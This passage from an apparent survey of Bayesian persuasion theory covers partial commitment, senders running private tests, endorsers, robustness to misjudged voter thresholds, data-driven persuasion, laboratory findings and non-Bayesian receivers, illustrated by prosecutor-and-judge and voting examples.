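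How far the sender falls below the bound depends on how weak his commitment is. In *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022), the sender announces a signal, then learns the state and chooses a revised message. The receiver gets a message from the announced signal with probability ρ and the revised message otherwise, without knowing which it is.

If the prosecutor can report anything, his revised message is always g. The judge convicts after g only if at most 3/7 of innocent defendants produce it, so 1 − ρ can be at most 3/7 and ρ must be at least 4/7. At ρ = 0.8, the prosecutor makes up for the lies the judge expects by announcing a stricter test, which gives g for only 2/7 of the innocent. The share of them who produce g is then 0.8 × 2/7 + 0.2 = 3/7, and the judge still convicts 60 percent of defendants.

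Suppose that he can withhold evidence but cannot lie. Given the chance to revise, he proves guilt when the defendant is guilty and says nothing otherwise. (He could also say nothing about the guilty, but the model assumes that he tells the truth when doing so does not hurt him.) At ρ = 0.8, he announces that he will say nothing about all of the guilty defendants and some of the innocent ones. Of 100 defendants, he proves 6 guilty and says nothing about the other 24 guilty ones. The judge convicts when he says nothing only if at most 24 of those defendants are innocent, so he says nothing about 24 innocent ones and she convicts 54 defendants in total.

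| Chance that the announced signal applies | Convictions if he can report anything | Convictions if he can only withhold |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 30% |
| 60% | 60% | 30% |
| 80% | 60% | 54% |
| 100% | 60% | 60% |

A ban on lying helps a prosecutor whom the judge would otherwise never believe. At higher values of ρ, the ban reduces his convictions, because proof of guilt is more convincing than a conviction requires.

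### Tests that nobody else sees

Kamenica and Gentzkow let a sender withhold verifiable results as long as the receiver knows which test he ran. Arieli and Stewart drop this condition. Their sender runs his tests in private, the receiver doesn't know how many he could run, and he shows her only the results he likes.

Suppose the prosecutor is equally likely to be able to run one test or two, and shows the judge a positive result if he gets one. Each test is always positive for the guilty and is positive for 32 percent of the innocent. With two tests, about 54 percent of the innocent get at least one positive result. The average of the two rates is 3/7, so he again convicts 60 percent of defendants. If the judge knew that he could run only one test, a positive result would imply a 0.57 probability of guilt. Because the judge allows for the chance that he ran two, the judge instead puts the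 probability at exactly 0.5.

Arieli and Stewart prove that the sender can get his full-commitment payoff in some equilibrium under two conditions. He must always be able to run at least one test, and the receiver must be able to punish an unfamiliar test with an action the sender likes no better than any action his best signal leads to. The second condition always holds if the sender cares only about what the receiver does, but it may fail if he also cares about the state. In one of their examples, the sender gains if the receiver takes an action when it is bad for her, and loses if she takes it when it is good for her. With a spare test, he can learn that the action would be good for her and not tell her. If he is able to do this often enough, he cannot get the full-commitment payoff in any equilibrium.

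The first condition matters for the prosecutor. If he has no test 5 percent of the time, the judge must acquit whenever the prosecutor is silent, because if silence led to conviction, he would hide every bad result. Guilty defendants he could not test then go free, and his conviction rate falls to 57 percent.

Dai and colleagues study a sender who runs his first test in public and may then run others in secret. The option of secret tests is a problem for a sender who seeks votes. In the electorate where 60 percent of voters have a threshold of 0.4 and 40 percent have a threshold of 0.8, his best signal at a prior of 0.6 produces beliefs of 0.4 and 0.8. Suppose the belief is 0.4 and he can run a second, conclusive test. If he had to publish the result, he would win every vote with probability 0.4 and none otherwise, which is worse than the 60 percent he already has. But if he can run the test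 in secret and publish only good news, he wins every vote with probability 0.4 and keeps his 60 percent the rest of the time, for an average of 76 percent.

Voters who suspect this will draw a conclusion from his silence. If they think half of all senders have a spare test, hearing nothing more lowers their belief from 0.4 to 0.25, and they all vote no.

Dai and colleagues call a belief credible if the sender could not gain by revealing any state that the receiver still thinks possible. They consider problems in which higher states lead to higher actions and the sender always prefers a higher action. In these problems, the sender can get his full payoff whatever the receiver believes about his number of spare tests if and only if his best signal produces only credible beliefs. If it produces a belief that is not credible, a sender with an extra test can copy one with fewer, then run a conclusive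 test and publish the result only if it helps. Each extra test therefore adds to his payoff. If many numbers of tests are likely enough, these gains add up to more than any sender could receive, so the full payoff is impossible.

The prosecutor's beliefs of 0 and 0.5 are both credible, as are the beliefs produced by any sender who only wants to win a public vote. Such a sender has nothing left to gain after a winning message. After a losing one, no further evidence could win the vote, because if any could, his signal would already have used it.

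Even so, the prosecutor may not get his full payoff. If the judge thinks he could have hidden any number of tests, there is also an equilibrium in which she assumes he is hiding proof of innocence unless he proves guilt, and only 30 percent of defendants are convicted. If she knows exactly how many tests he has left, he can avoid this by running uninformative tests until none are left and publishing all the results, which shows that he has hidden nothing.

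Arieli and Stewart's basic definition of equilibrium lets voters disregard conclusive proof that they did not expect the sender to offer, so their result may help a vote-seeking sender less than it seems to. If Arieli and Stewart require voters to believe such proof, their condition matches Dai and colleagues' when the sender cares only about the receiver's action.

### Choosing an endorser

A sender can avoid the need for commitment by replacing the experiment with an endorser, as Alonso and Câmara propose. The endorser doesn't have to promise anything, because telling voters which proposals to pass serves his own interests.

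In the electorate with triangular thresholds, the politician's best signal under a two-thirds rule pools all proposals with quality above 0.184. He can get the same result from an endorser who gains from proposals above that quality and loses from the rest, and so recommends a proposal exactly when its quality is above 0.184.

An endorser with a threshold of 0.15 recommends slightly too many proposals. Voters who hear his recommendation expect a quality of only 0.575, but the marginal voter needs 0.592, so nothing passes. An endorser with a threshold of 0.25 is stricter than necessary, but 75 percent of proposals still pass, compared with 82 percent under the best threshold.

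### Misjudging a threshold

Most of the best signals leave the marginal voter indifferent, so a sender who underestimates that voter's threshold even slightly can lose every time. The table gives the sender's chances of winning at a prior of 0.3.

| Belief the sender aims for | Wins if threshold is 0.50 | Wins if threshold is 0.51 | Wins if threshold is 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 60% | 0% | 0% |
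| 0.51 | 58.8% | 58.8% | 0% |
| 0.55 | 54.5% | 54.5% | 54.5% |

Aiming for a posterior of 0.55 instead of 0.5 lowers the sender's chance of persuading the voter by only about five percentage points. He should aim for 0.5 only if he is more than 91 percent sure that the threshold is no higher than that. A density cap would also force him to aim above the threshold by a similar margin. He needs a margin in case he is wrong about the voter's prior too, since a signal designed to raise a prior of 0.3 to 0.5 raises a prior of 0.29 to only 0.488.

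Private messages make the sender more vulnerable to a mistake about a single voter. Suppose a proposal needs two of three votes to pass, and the sender thinks all three voters have a threshold of 0.5, but the third voter's is 0.51. The public signal still wins 60 percent of the time, because the other two vote yes together. The private signal would have won 75 percent of the time if he had been right about the third voter. Out of every 100 proposals, it would have passed 45 bad ones, 30 of which needed her vote. Without her vote, it wins only 45 percent of the time.

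In the table, a small margin solves the problem. Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky (2026), in *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences*, work out when this is possible with a single receiver. The sender needs an optimal signal for which each belief it produces leads to an action that is best for the receiver over a full range of beliefs, not only at a point or along a line. If she has several actions that are always equally good for her, he must also be indifferent between them at that belief. When these conditions hold, small errors about her payoffs reduce his payoff only slightly, whether he prepares for the worst case or minimizes his regret. The same conditions determine whether he can get nearly his full payoff when she breaks ties against him.

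The economic reform that helps one of three equally large sectors fails this test, because it passes only if workers with even odds break ties in the politician's favour. If workers in the winning sector gain 0.99 instead of 1, each group needs a probability of more than one half that its own sector will win. Two groups can't both have that, so no signal can get the reform passed. Voters A, B and C gained 1.1 and lost 1, so each needed a probability of only 0.476, which left the sender room for error.

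Gradwohl and colleagues show that such failures are exceptional, in the sense that almost any small change in the receiver's payoffs removes them. They also warn that no single margin of error is safe in every problem. For example, a sender who faces a voter with a threshold of 0.99 can only aim between 0.99 and 1. They add that some of the exceptions are quite natural. For example, an official who is punished for approving a bad application, but not for refusing a good one, will approve only if he is certain.

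In their example, a job candidate is equally likely to be qualified or not, and values a long contract at 1, a short one at 0.1 and rejection at 0. If the recruiter is indifferent between the two contracts for a candidate he knows is qualified, and breaks ties in her favour, full disclosure gives her 0.5 on average. If he even slightly prefers the short contract, she can never get the long one, and her best payoff is below 0.1. If she prepares for the worst, she aims only for the short contract and could miss out on at least 0.4 if the long one was available. With full disclosure, the most she could miss out on is less than 0.1.

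### A sender who knows only past decisions

A sender may know the threshold but not the prior. Rosenthal (2025), in *Data-Driven Persuasion*, considers a new prosecutor whose only data is that the judge convicts 40 percent of defendants. The judge knows the prior probability of guilt and convicts when the evidence raises that probability to at least 0.5. If earlier prosecutors maximized convictions, half of those convicted were guilty and nobody else was, so the prior is 0.2. If they maximized acquittals, everyone convicted was guilty, and so was half of the rest, so the prior is 0.7.

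The new prosecutor does best to design his test for a prior of 0.2. The test is positive for every guilty defendant and 25 percent of innocent ones, which guarantees a conviction rate of at least 40 percent. If the prior is actually 0.3, he convicts 47.5 percent of defendants. If he had known this, he would have convicted 60 percent.

The guarantee fails when there are two actions and more than two states. The sender can't tell from a record of approvals whether earlier senders mixed the good proposals with mildly bad ones or with very bad ones, and a signal that is best in one case falls short in the other. Rosenthal proves that no signal is then sure to do as well as the past ones. The sender can restore the guarantee by learning the probability of each state in which the receiver would want to refuse.

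### How people behave in the laboratory

Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego tested their model of partial commitment on 384 students at New York University. The details here are from the 2019 working paper, *Rules and Commitment in Communication*. An urn held two blue balls and one red ball. The receiver won $2 if she guessed the colour of the drawn ball, and the sender won $2 if she guessed red. The prior probability of red was therefore 1/3, and the threshold for guessing red was 0.5. A sender with full commitment should report "red" for every red ball and half of the blue ones, and would then win two thirds of the time.

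The students kept the same role for 25 rounds and changed partners between rounds. The analysis uses the last ten rounds. The announced signal applied 20, 80 or 100 percent of the time. Some senders could report anything, while others could only tell the truth or withhold it. The researchers measured how much the senders revealed by the correlation between the colour of the ball and the guess that a perfect Bayesian would have made. This correlation is 0 if the sender reveals nothing useful and 1 if the sender reveals everything.

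| Chance that the announced signal applies | Can report anything: theory | Can report anything: observed | Can only withhold: theory | Can only withhold: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Stronger commitment made senders more informative when they could lie and less informative when they couldn't, as the theory predicts. But the size of the effect did not match the theory. Under full commitment, a ban on lying should make no difference, yet senders revealed far more when they could not lie.

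Senders made most of their mistakes when announcing their signals. When commitment was 80 percent, their revised messages had correlations of 0.02 if they could lie and 0.99 if they couldn't, close to the predicted 0 and 1. Fréchette and colleagues think that some senders are "commitment blind" and announce whatever they would say if they had no commitment, so they reveal too little when they can lie and too much when they can't. A statistical model that includes such senders accounts for a considerable part of the gap.

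Receivers did not follow Bayes' rule either. Under full commitment, the correlation between the ball and their guesses was 0.22 when senders could lie and 0.68 when they couldn't, compared with 0.34 and 0.77 for a perfect Bayesian. But most behaved as if they had a personal threshold and guessed red when the evidence passed it. These thresholds differed between people with identical payoffs, so a real sender may face voters with different thresholds even if they all have the same stakes.

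Senders may behave more as the theory predicts when their task is simpler. Fréchette and colleagues report that Nguyen (2017) let senders choose from a short list of ready-made signals, and that a large share of them chose well, given how receivers behaved. The urn experiment paired each sender with one receiver, so its results don't directly show how people target majorities.

### Voters who under-react to evidence

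Many people change their beliefs less than Bayes' rule requires. Azrieli and Das (2026) study such receivers in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*. In one version, a receiver with prior p who should move to belief μ moves only to αp + (1 − α)μ. Azrieli and Das credit Geoffroy de Clippel and Xu Zhang (2022) with showing that the sender can still use the concave closure to find his best single signal.

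For a single public message, under-reaction has the same effect as a change of threshold. A voter with threshold t votes like a Bayesian whose threshold is

(t − αp) ÷ (1 − α).

Suppose that the prior is 0.3 and that voters move only three quarters of the way from the prior to the Bayesian posterior, so α is 0.25. Thresholds of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8 then act like 0.43, 0.57 and 0.97. In the three-type electorate, a sender who wants a simple majority succeeds 53 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent when voters update fully. A sender who wants as many votes as possible switches his target from the sceptics, whose threshold is 0.8, to the middle group. This gives him an average of 31.8 percent of the vote, compared with 31.0 percent if he still targeted the sceptics.

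Under-reaction also gives the sender a reason to release information in stages, which never helps him with Bayesian voters. Suppose the judge under-reacts in the same way. With a single test, she convicts 53 percent of defendants. When the test proves a defendant innocent, she still thinks there is a 7.5 percent chance that he is guilty. The prosecutor can then order a second test, which would be positive for every guilty defendant and for 4.5 percent of innocent ones. She convicts if it is positive, which raises the conviction rate to 55 percent.

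Azrieli and Das show that a sender gains from such repetition in many standard problems, but his power over these receivers remains limited. He has much more power over people who treat several related reports as independent. According to Azrieli and Das, Levy and colleagues (2022) found that a sender can give such people any distribution of beliefs he likes in each state.
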